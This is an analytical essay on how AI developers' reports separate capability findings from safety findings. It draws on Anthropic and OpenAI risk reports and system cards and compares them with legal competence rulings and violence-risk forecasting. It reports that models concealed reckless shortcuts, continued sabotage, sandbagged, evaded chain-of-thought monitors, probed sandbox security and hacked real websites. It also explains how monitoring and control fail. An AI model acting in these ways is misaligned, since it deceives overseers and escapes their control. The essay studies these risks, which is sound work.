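A model may be capable of serious harm or not, and well behaved or not. The four combinations call for different safety findings:

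| Model | Expected harm | What would overturn the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Not capable, well behaved | Low, because it seldom attempts harm and would usually fail | A large gain in ability, or worse behaviour and some gain in ability |
| Not capable, badly behaved | Low, but only because its attempts fail | Any substantial gain in ability, including from new tools |
| Capable, well behaved | Low if the good behaviour holds outside the tests | Retraining, theft of the weights, or a situation the tests missed |
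| Capable, badly behaved | High, unless safeguards stop nearly every attempt | Better safeguards or much tighter limits on use |

An incapable, badly behaved model is the easiest to misjudge, because its record of harm looks like that of a well-behaved one. Suppose a small model tries to break into a locked server in 1 run in 100, but only 1 attempt in 100,000 would work. With no monitor, it would cause one break-in in 10 million runs, so a finding that it is safe would be correct. The company then gives it better hacking tools, which raise its success rate to 10 per cent. It still tries as often, but it now causes 10,000 break-ins in 10 million runs, and the safety finding no longer holds.

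Inability can also support a safety finding less directly. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, claimed that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matched what its developer intended. Part of the evidence was the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. A claim like this needs new evidence for each more capable model, even if that model behaves just as well in every test.

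### Whether more capable models behave better

This would matter less if good behaviour improved along with ability. In 2024 researchers found that scores on many safety benchmarks did rise with general capability. They considered this a flaw in the benchmarks, because a developer could appear to make progress on safety merely by building a more capable model.

PropensityBench gave a different result. Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's score with its rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. According to the chart's caption, more capable models were slightly more likely to choose the forbidden tool, but according to the text they were slightly safer. This discrepancy hardly matters, because with 12 models a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The design may also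 explain part of the contrast with the 2024 result, since choosing the forbidden tool takes no skill.

A developer cannot assume that a more capable model will behave better. Even when capability and behaviour both improve, as Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, the risk can still rise.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April assessment covered the risk that Mythos Preview would misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by tampering with safety research or copying its own weights to an outside server. It did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any released so far.

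Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It explained the increase by comparing the model to a skilled, careful mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Anthropic's staff similarly gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. The model was also much better at software engineering and hacking, and therefore at getting round restrictions.

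The model also sometimes took reckless measures to get past obstacles in difficult tasks, and in rare cases early versions seemed to cover this up. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty or concealment of this kind in fewer than 1 in 500,000 of the model's responses. An outside group found that an early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage when placed partway through AI research that already contained small acts of it.

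Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. This is the formula above with its last two terms merged, though Anthropic used words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of numbers. It rated its reasons for expecting the model not to cause harm as moderate at best. Several moderate reasons can together support a finding of very low risk, but only if they would not all fail together.

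Anthropic was confident that tests would have revealed bad intentions and that monitors would catch bad actions. Both judgments relied on the model's limited ability to act covertly, so they might be wrong together. The evidence for that limit was mixed. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, its success rate was 3.8 per cent, up from about zero for earlier models. When told to act only if confident, it attempted a single task and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Another test showed no clear improvement, and over long conversations the model could not reliably keep a password secret. If the model is better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, it is more likely both to have hidden a dangerous tendency and to get past the monitors.

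Anthropic also expected monitoring to work because a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It calculated that even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there is about a 63 per cent chance of either no attacks or at least two. But 37 of those 63 percentage points are the chance of no attacks. At this rate, about 58 per cent of the cases with any attack would have only one, so the monitor would often have only one chance to detect an attack. The argument is stronger for a model that attacks often, and Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to have exactly this rate.

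In October 2025 Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating changed again in August 2026, when Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August assessment also covered a newer internal model, about which Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

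According to thezvi, the August report divides risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that is not prevented. Many of its claims again depend on models lacking strong covert abilities, and the evidence for that comes largely from tests. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic missed 141,006 instances in which models under test had unintended internet access, including three in which they hacked real websites. It found them only in a later review, after similar problems at OpenAI. These instances went unnoticed without any model needing to hide them, so it is harder to be confident that Anthropic's monitors would catch a model that was hiding something.

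## How developers' reports join or separate the findings

Readers can check a developer's report on a model for three things: what the model can do, apart from any claim that it is safe; how much harm the developer expects from a stated use; and how the developer got from the first finding to the second. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal on the first two, but the third is usually the weakest part of what they publish.

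### OpenAI's two internal reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates capability findings from safety findings more clearly than most policies. It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and the higher Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

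Before a release, staff run automated capability tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to interpret them. An internal group of leaders then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs slower tests with human experts. The group can decide this without knowing anything about the safeguards.

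A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The same group considers it alongside the capability level and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the plan. OpenAI says in a footnote that the two reports are similar to an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

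The Safeguards Report covers more than safeguards in the usual sense. If the concern is that a model will cause harm by itself, OpenAI lets staff argue that the model has good values or reliably follows instructions, which are claims about propensity, or that it cannot carry out the harmful task alone, which is a capability finding. The capability argument is legitimate, but it means that a gain in ability can undermine the Safeguards Report as well as the Capabilities Report.

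The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. A model could then pass with safeguards that would previously have failed. A reader of that safety finding would need to know whether OpenAI had judged all the risk from its model or only what the model added to existing risk.

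OpenAI staff write both reports for the internal group. The company promises to publish the test results and its reasons for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them, so outsiders rely mostly on the system card.

### The GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Its chapter on severe risks has separate sections on capabilities and safeguards, and the alignment results are in their own chapter, so readers can look up the capability finding alone.

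The summary at the front separates the two kinds of finding less clearly. Its first point begins with the finding that the models are better at hacking than their predecessors but do not reach Critical, because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. The same point also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A hurried reader could easily take these findings, one about ability and the other about propensity, for a single result about hacking.

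OpenAI treats all three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but the label covers different abilities and protections. In the summary, OpenAI says Sol and Terra can find software flaws and build parts of attacks. It also describes new classifiers that monitor those two models' internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Someone choosing Luna can tell from the label that OpenAI thought safeguards were necessary, but not how close Luna's abilities are to Sol's or which of Sol's protections it has.

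The summary's figures on safeguards are also hard to use. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They could be catching many more attacks or stopping many more innocent customers, and OpenAI accepts that they do get in the way of some. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an older type of chip to search for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures the effort put into the search, not how often an attacker would succeed.

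OpenAI gives better evidence on more ordinary harms. It took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to count the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the rule on harassment. It also forecast that replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. When OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

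This is close to what a safety finding should contain, which is a rate for a stated use with an estimate of the error. It leaves out the filters around the model, so the actual rates should be lower. It also helps little with catastrophic misuse, because a sample of ordinary conversations will contain few people trying to build weapons.

### Astra: a capability finding published alone

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published a capability finding about Astra, a model that it had not released and had not yet judged safe. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan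 and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

The statement contained no test scores, so outsiders could not check its conclusion. It was still valuable because it gave network defenders some warning, and nobody could mistake it for a claim that Astra was fit for release. If OpenAI had waited until it could publish both findings together, the warning would have come about three and a half weeks later.

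Astra then moved quickly towards release:

- On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: Astra's possible rating, and the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was also rewriting its safety framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success.
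- On 28 August OpenAI restarted the paused run.
- On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying users and developers to follow within days.

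It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule during those weeks. The April 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In a separate policy, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Together, these suggest that work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August unless OpenAI had already specified such safeguards. OpenAI instead stopped the work that fell short of its new controls, paused some training for two weeks, and then continued on a smaller scale. This may have been safe enough, but neither the 7 August statement nor the 1 September post sets out a Critical standard against which to judge it.

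### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra* (2026), has separate headings for capabilities, protection against misuse, and alignment. On capabilities, it reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two zero-days that nobody had given it.

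Experts then had Astra work on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are impressive, but they cover only two targets. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so part of OpenAI's conclusion must rest on judgement or on results not in the post.

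In the main misuse result, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But an attacker who tried ten different methods, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once.

That calculation overstates the danger in practice, because the test requests were attempts to jailbreak the model and Astra has other protections behind the refusals. Classifiers check conversations, OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards, and accounts that seem risky face stricter limits. But the post does not include an estimate of how often an attack would get through all these layers, or a rate that would have been too high. Under the framework, staff must choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard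 and a level it has to reach. OpenAI did not publish those levels next to the results, so readers cannot check how it got from a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent to the conclusion that the model was safe enough to release.

The two findings also describe somewhat different products. The V8 results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved users more of Astra's hacking ability. This is the right choice for a capability finding, but the decision to release Astra widely depended on its default form. A reader who combined the findings without noticing this difference would think that every subscriber was getting a tool for breaking into browsers.

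Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own flaws. Neither a capability finding nor a finding that the release is safe shows whether the limits are worth that drawback.

### "Most aligned" and harder to monitor

In the same post, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but added that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it.

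Sorting the results by type shows how mixed they are:

| Result | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get at the security systems around a hacking test | None, against 56% of tests | Propensity |
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused permission | Never attempted | Propensity |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding jobs | About half as many | Propensity, as far as the monitor can see it |
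| Incriminating content in the chain of thought | Less likely | Weaker monitoring |
| Deliberate underperformance when testers pushed it to evade monitors | Undetected | Capability, and weaker monitoring |
| Sabotage when testers asked for it | Sometimes evaded the internal monitors | Capability, and weaker monitoring |

The first three results favour Astra, but the last three make them harder to trust. Suppose that in a set of jobs Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of these cases. Astra misbehaves 80 times, but it reveals less, so the monitor flags only 40. Astra would have half as many flags as Sol even though it misbehaved only a fifth less often.

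OpenAI's real figures come from more than 54,000 simulated coding jobs, and the improvement may well be large. The tests that offered Astra a tempting shortcut also suggest a large improvement, and they did not depend only on what it wrote in its reasoning. But the number of flags depends on both how the model behaves and how much the monitor catches, so OpenAI would need a separate estimate of how much the monitor misses to say how far the behaviour has improved.

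To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both sides, and on 9 September it added a caution. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a new statement in the alignment chapter that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. Readers should consider a lack of failures along with the failures that remain, the signs that Astra recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. Even if the model never recognised a test, no attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule.

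Sol's results depend heavily on the choice of test. In July OpenAI wrote that Sol's rates of exceeding the user's intent in coding jobs "remain low". In September the same model targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests. The two results are consistent because the September tests used very hard hacking tasks, told the model to develop attacks, and ran without the usual safeguards. Readers need to know each rate and the situation it applies to, because "well aligned" or "poorly aligned" would be a poor summary of either result.

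### Safety cases

OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, a format designed to show the missing step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

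OpenAI had reason to look at training as well as release. On 20 September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it did not resume until 1 October. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

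A safety case for the hypothetical software model might begin with the claim that selling it to vetted firms is unlikely to cause a damaging break-in. The company would concede that the model can break into eight of ten practice networks. It would argue that the model rarely tries to break in unless asked, that criminals cannot easily become customers, and that the monitor would stop most attempts. Each claim would have its own evidence. A critic who thought the monitor unreliable could see which part of the argument depended on it, and how much of the argument would still hold if the monitor failed.

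A safety case can still contain a bad argument. The people who write it often want the model released, and they can leave out awkward evidence or treat two claims as independent when both would fail together. But they have to write the argument down, and mistakes are easier to find in a written argument than in the statement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

### Anthropic's change of approach

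Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy linked capability findings to safety findings with a fixed rule. If a model crossed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to meet a set standard for protecting the weights, for safeguards on release, or for both. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in May 2025, still used this rule. The step from capability to safeguards was easy to check because Anthropic had written it down before testing the model.

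Anthropic could change the standard that the rule required. Version 2.2 narrowed the standard for protecting the weights so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Two models that crossed the same threshold, one before May 2025 and one after, could therefore have faced different requirements.

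The larger difficulty was that Anthropic's obligations depended on a yes-or-no answer that tests could no longer provide. If a model crossed one threshold, for the ability to do AI research, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the risks that the model would pursue goals of its own and explaining what it had done about them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

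Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because Anthropic stated its capability finding, admitted that the finding was shaky, and did the safety work that the opposite finding would have required.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced a published list of safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's released models. Thresholds remain, but Anthropic must now mainly assess how much risk there is and argue for its answer. Readers get a more explicit safety finding than before, but the capability finding may be harder to recover, because Anthropic now says less about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place.

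Anthropic has changed the new policy three times:

- In April, after readers complained that its threshold for AI research was unclear, version 3.1 explained that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, and not the productivity of researchers.
- Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
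- In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which many models already met on a literal reading.

Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic may pause development even if the policy does not require it. Any company may do that, and it does not replace a rule specifying when Anthropic must pause. Under the old policy, an outsider could point to a crossed threshold and a missing safeguard, but an outsider who disagrees now has to challenge an argument, much of which rests on evidence only Anthropic holds. The blogger thezvi made this kind of challenge to the August Risk Report, criticising it because many of its claims depend on tests showing weak covert abilities. The Trust's power to order an outside review partly answers the objection, if the Trust uses it and the reviewers see enough of the evidence.

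### From "very low" to "low"

The August change in Anthropic's misalignment rating could mean that the company had found something bad, or only that it had become less sure.

The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic cited are new findings. When a model under test gets onto the internet and attacks a real system, its developer learns about both the model's propensities and the controls that failed to contain it. But uncertainty had also grown, because Anthropic was less confident about the newer internal model covered in the report.

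By Anthropic's own account, the incidents affected the rating. It is hard to tell whether they would have been enough without the added uncertainty from saturated tests, because both lead to the same rating of "low". A reader who saw only that rating would not know which problem to ask about, though the two need different remedies. After an incident, the developer should repair the test environment and find out why the model behaved as it did, whereas saturation calls for harder tests.

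Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons is easier to interpret. It also got worse in August, because the company had discovered the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The change came entirely from the safeguards, with no sign that the models had become better at chemistry or biology. Anthropic could say so because it had recorded the safeguards separately from the results on ability. A similar breakdown of the misalignment rating would be useful, with one line each for what models had done, how well the controls had worked, and what the tests could no longer measure.

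### One model, two releases

Anthropic's paired releases keep the findings apart most clearly. In its November 2026 announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", it offered one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

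As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one capability finding covers both versions, but each needs its own safety finding. Mythos might fully answer a request that Fable blocks, so Anthropic relies much more on having chosen the right customers for Mythos. The most important evidence for Fable's safety is how often people get past the filters, while for Mythos it is how well Anthropic checks applicants, whether customers protect their accounts, and how quickly Anthropic would notice misuse.

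The release decisions also differed, with general access for one version and selective access for the other. This difference makes sense only if "dangerous" and "safe" depend on more than the model itself.

Some findings still apply to both versions. If someone stole the weights, neither the filters nor the checks on customers would limit the thief, so it would not matter which name the model had been sold under. A tendency to take reckless shortcuts could also appear in either version during ordinary work, where filters on dangerous subjects would not help.

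OpenAI did something similar with Astra but used one name for both the default version and the version with Daybreak Blue. People who read in the news that "Astra" can take over a browser are therefore left unsure who can make it do so. Separate names, or at least a safety finding for each level of access, would have made this clearer.

Meta's May 2026 report on Code World Model, a model for programming tasks, separates the evidence in another way, with one section on capabilities and another on propensities. The separation is particularly useful because Meta published the model's weights, so anyone can retrain it or run it without safeguards. Good propensity results are therefore reassuring only about people who use the model as Meta released it. The risk from someone who sets out to change the model has to be judged almost entirely from the capability findings.

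### What the EU expects in a model report

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires both findings in one report, along with the reasoning that connects them. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes the model's capabilities and propensities, the results of the risk analysis, and the safeguards. They must also justify their view that the remaining risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being acceptable.

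The last requirement is especially good. A developer might write, for example, that its finding holds only while the weights stay private, or only while the model cannot reliably evade a monitor. Anyone who later learned that the condition had failed would know that the finding needed to be reviewed. But the full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law. It commits OpenAI to documenting this justification, including the conditions under which it might fail. It also defines serious harm more broadly than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

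The framework sorts models into what OpenAI calls "risk tiers", a misleading name because the tiers mostly describe what a model can do. "Capability tiers" would be clearer. The top tier for cyberattacks has the same wording as the Critical threshold. Astra meets that threshold, so it belongs in the highest "risk" tier, although OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. A regulator who saw only the tier might think OpenAI had released a model it considered extremely dangerous.

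The tiers for loss of control are harder to rename, because they include behaviour as well as ability. A model in the first tier completes long tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations set up to encourage it. A model in the second tier works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded such monitors when testers asked it to, but not reliably. A single tier number cannot describe a model that is expert at its work but poor at evading detection, or the reverse. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects to change them.

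OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns. It thinks that monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may be the better safeguard, but it shows only what users have tried and the monitor has noticed. Without a test of how persuasive the model can be, OpenAI would have little idea how much harm to expect if the monitoring failed.

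## Where the comparison between a defendant and a model fails

The two legal questions match the two findings on a model only roughly. There are six main differences:

| | Defendant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Responsibility concerns one past act | Safety concerns many future uses |
| Direction | Too little ability stops a trial | Too much ability calls for restraint |
| Dependence | Competence is no part of responsibility | Capability is part of the evidence on safety |
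| Rights | Separation protects what the defendant says and his choice of defence | The model has no such rights |
| Identity and testing | One person, usually examined by an outsider | Many identical copies, often tested by the company that made them |
| Agency | A court can convict and punish | No court can convict a model at present |

A difference weakens the case for separate findings only if it removes a reason for having them.

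### One past act and many future uses

A jury deciding on criminal responsibility looks back at one act, while a safety finding is a forecast about thousands or millions of uses that have not happened yet. It is closer to a third question courts ask about some defendants, which is whether they are dangerous.

Terry Foucha's doctors had to address all three questions. Louisiana charged him with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Two doctors examined him, and the trial court found him unfit for trial, then fit four months later. The doctors reported that he had been unable to tell right from wrong at the time of the offence. In October 1984 the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a secure institution.

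In 1988 a panel at the facility holding Foucha reported no evidence of mental illness since his admission. It recommended releasing him on probation, with conditions such as staying off drugs and alcohol. The judge consulted the same two doctors who had examined Foucha before trial. They thought he had recovered from what was probably a drug-induced psychosis, but that he had an antisocial personality, which they did not consider a mental disease. He had also been in several fights. One doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was no danger to anyone, so the judge ruled him dangerous and sent him back.

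Foucha was fit for trial, insane at the time of the burglary, no longer ill and, in the judge's view, still dangerous. No one could have inferred any of these findings from the others.

The panel's recommendation resembles a safety finding because it concerned how Foucha would behave under stated conditions and included urine tests to check that he was meeting them. If he had stopped taking the tests, the recommendation would have lost much of its support, just as a safety finding does when a developer switches off a monitor. An insanity verdict has no such conditions, because nothing Foucha did later could change what he had understood during the burglary.

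The Supreme Court ruled for Foucha by five votes to four. A state may hold someone acquitted by reason of insanity only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous, and Louisiana no longer claimed that Foucha was ill. The state had also made him prove that he was not dangerous, although no witness had positively said that he would be. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought a narrower law might be acceptable if it matched the length and kind of detention to the danger.

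This burden of proof should not carry over to models. A doctor's doubts could not justify confining Foucha indefinitely, because he had a right to liberty. But if testers cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, their doubt is a good reason for stronger safeguards, which may inconvenience customers but do not imprison anyone.

### How accurately experts predict violence

Decades of research on predicting violence suggest how much confidence a forecast of harm deserves. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples totalling 24,847 people. Tools for predicting violence had rated 92 per cent of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but only 36 per cent of the others as low risk.

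What these figures mean in practice depends on how common violence is. The median rate in the studies of violence was 32 per cent. Among patients discharged from secure hospitals, the rate of violent reoffending is only about 4 per cent a year, according to Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*. For 1,000 people, and assuming that the tools work equally well in both groups, the results would be:

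| | If 32% become violent | If 4% become violent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high risk | 730 | 651 |
| Of these, later violent | 294 (40%) | 37 (6%) |
| Rated low risk | 270 | 349 |
| Of these, later violent | 26 (9%) | 3 (1%) |

When violence is rare, nearly everyone a violence-prediction tool flags is harmless. Morse warns of the same problem in *Mental Disorder and Criminal Justice* and puts the best accuracy at close to 70 per cent, for short-term predictions about the highest-risk groups. A filter that looks for the rare customer planning an attack will likewise stop mostly innocent people unless it is far more precise than these tools.

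A more recent review is no more encouraging. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals. They could pool results on violent reoffending for four risk assessment tools, which had areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.72. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who reoffended had a higher risk score than one who did not, so guessing would give 0.5. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one study had checked calibration, meaning whether about 10 per cent of patients given a 10 per cent risk go on to reoffend.

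Forecasts can also become less accurate with time. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested a Swedish tool called FoVOx on 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. The tool had scored 0.77 on the patients its developers used to build it, but it scored 0.69 on the newer group for reoffending within a year. An updated version scored 0.77, but on the patients used to build that version, so its score may also fall. The results also depended heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 20 per cent risk, the original tool identified only 2 per cent of the patients who reoffended within a year, because very few patients scored that high.

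Psychiatrists have some idea how often these forecasts fail, because researchers have followed thousands of people after discharge. Developers have released far fewer models, and they keep changing the safeguards. OpenAI could check its forecasts of rule-breaking replies against real conversations only because such replies are common enough to count, and nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic misuse.

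The difference in time therefore weakens the analogy between safety and responsibility, but it gives a new reason for separate findings. Testers can directly observe a model breaking into eight of ten practice networks. They can only forecast how much harm its customers will cause next year, and that forecast is usually much less certain. A single rating would hide this difference in confidence.

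### Too little ability and too much

A defendant must reach a minimum level of competence to be tried, whereas a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. To avoid a trial, a defendant may pretend to be less able than he is. A developer that wants to release a model also benefits from a low result, and may stop looking for hidden abilities too soon without meaning to deceive anyone.

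Courts and cautious developers can treat doubt in a similar way, but with different consequences. California presumes that a defendant is competent unless someone proves otherwise, and the Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Medina v. California* (1992). According to the AAPL Practice Resource, Medina had several outbursts at his competence hearing, but the jury found him competent after six days of evidence, including conflicting expert testimony. A developer makes much the same presumption when it assumes that a model has an ability it cannot rule out. The presumption exposed Medina to a trial and a death sentence, whereas for a model it leads to more protection for other people.

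Precaution can also distort the record. In *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, a 2026 study of two Swedish emergency psychiatric units, a staff member described rating unfamiliar patients as high risk "just to be safe" and admitted that this might be inaccurate. Another saw little harm in it, because nobody would mistreat the patient as a result. That is reasonable if the rating only leads to extra care, but a later reader cannot tell whether "high risk" means a history of violence or an almost empty file. A developer can avoid this by recording a capability as unknown and stating separately that it has chosen to act as if the model has it.

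Treating an unfit defendant also differs from making a model safer. Treatment aims to raise the defendant's ability, so the court needs a new competence finding. Adding a filter or monitor leaves a model's ability unchanged, so only the safety finding needs to change. A developer could instead try to remove an ability, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. That could change both findings, but testers would first have to try to restore the ability by retraining the model, because it might only be hidden. Taylor and colleagues restored hidden abilities in models with a single demonstration.

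In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how long a state may hold a defendant while trying to make him fit for trial. Theon Jackson was deaf, could not speak, read or write, and had the mental level of a pre-school child. Indiana charged him with robbing two women of nine dollars' worth of property. The trial court committed him until he became "sane", although the doctors doubted he would ever be able to take part in a trial and the state had no facility that could teach him to communicate.

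Jackson had been confined for three and a half years when the Court ruled in his favour. It held that a state may confine an unfit defendant only for the reasonable time it needs to decide whether he is likely to become fit in the foreseeable future. If he is, the state may keep him longer only if he is making progress towards fitness. If he is not, it must begin ordinary civil commitment proceedings or release him. *Forty Years After Jackson v. Indiana* reports that 30 per cent of states still had no limit on confinement in 2007, and another 22 per cent tied the limit to the penalty for the alleged crime, which could be life.

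Part of this rule would be useful for models. A developer that temporarily restricts a model should explain the purpose and set a date to review its progress, because the restriction also limits people who could use the model well. But Jackson's right to release has no equivalent for models. If a developer works on safeguards for three years and none of them is good enough, it should keep withholding the model.

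### Capability as evidence about safety

Jackson also asked the Court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the evidence already showed he had not been criminally responsible. The Court declined, calling responsibility "a distinct issue" from competence and noting that the competence hearing had only touched on it. One doctor had testified at the hearing that Jackson probably knew the basic difference between right and wrong.

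A model's expected harm depends partly on how likely it is to succeed at a harmful act, so capability and safety are not distinct in the way that fitness for trial and criminal responsibility are. This rules out the strictest form of separation, in which the people judging safety do not see the evidence on capability.

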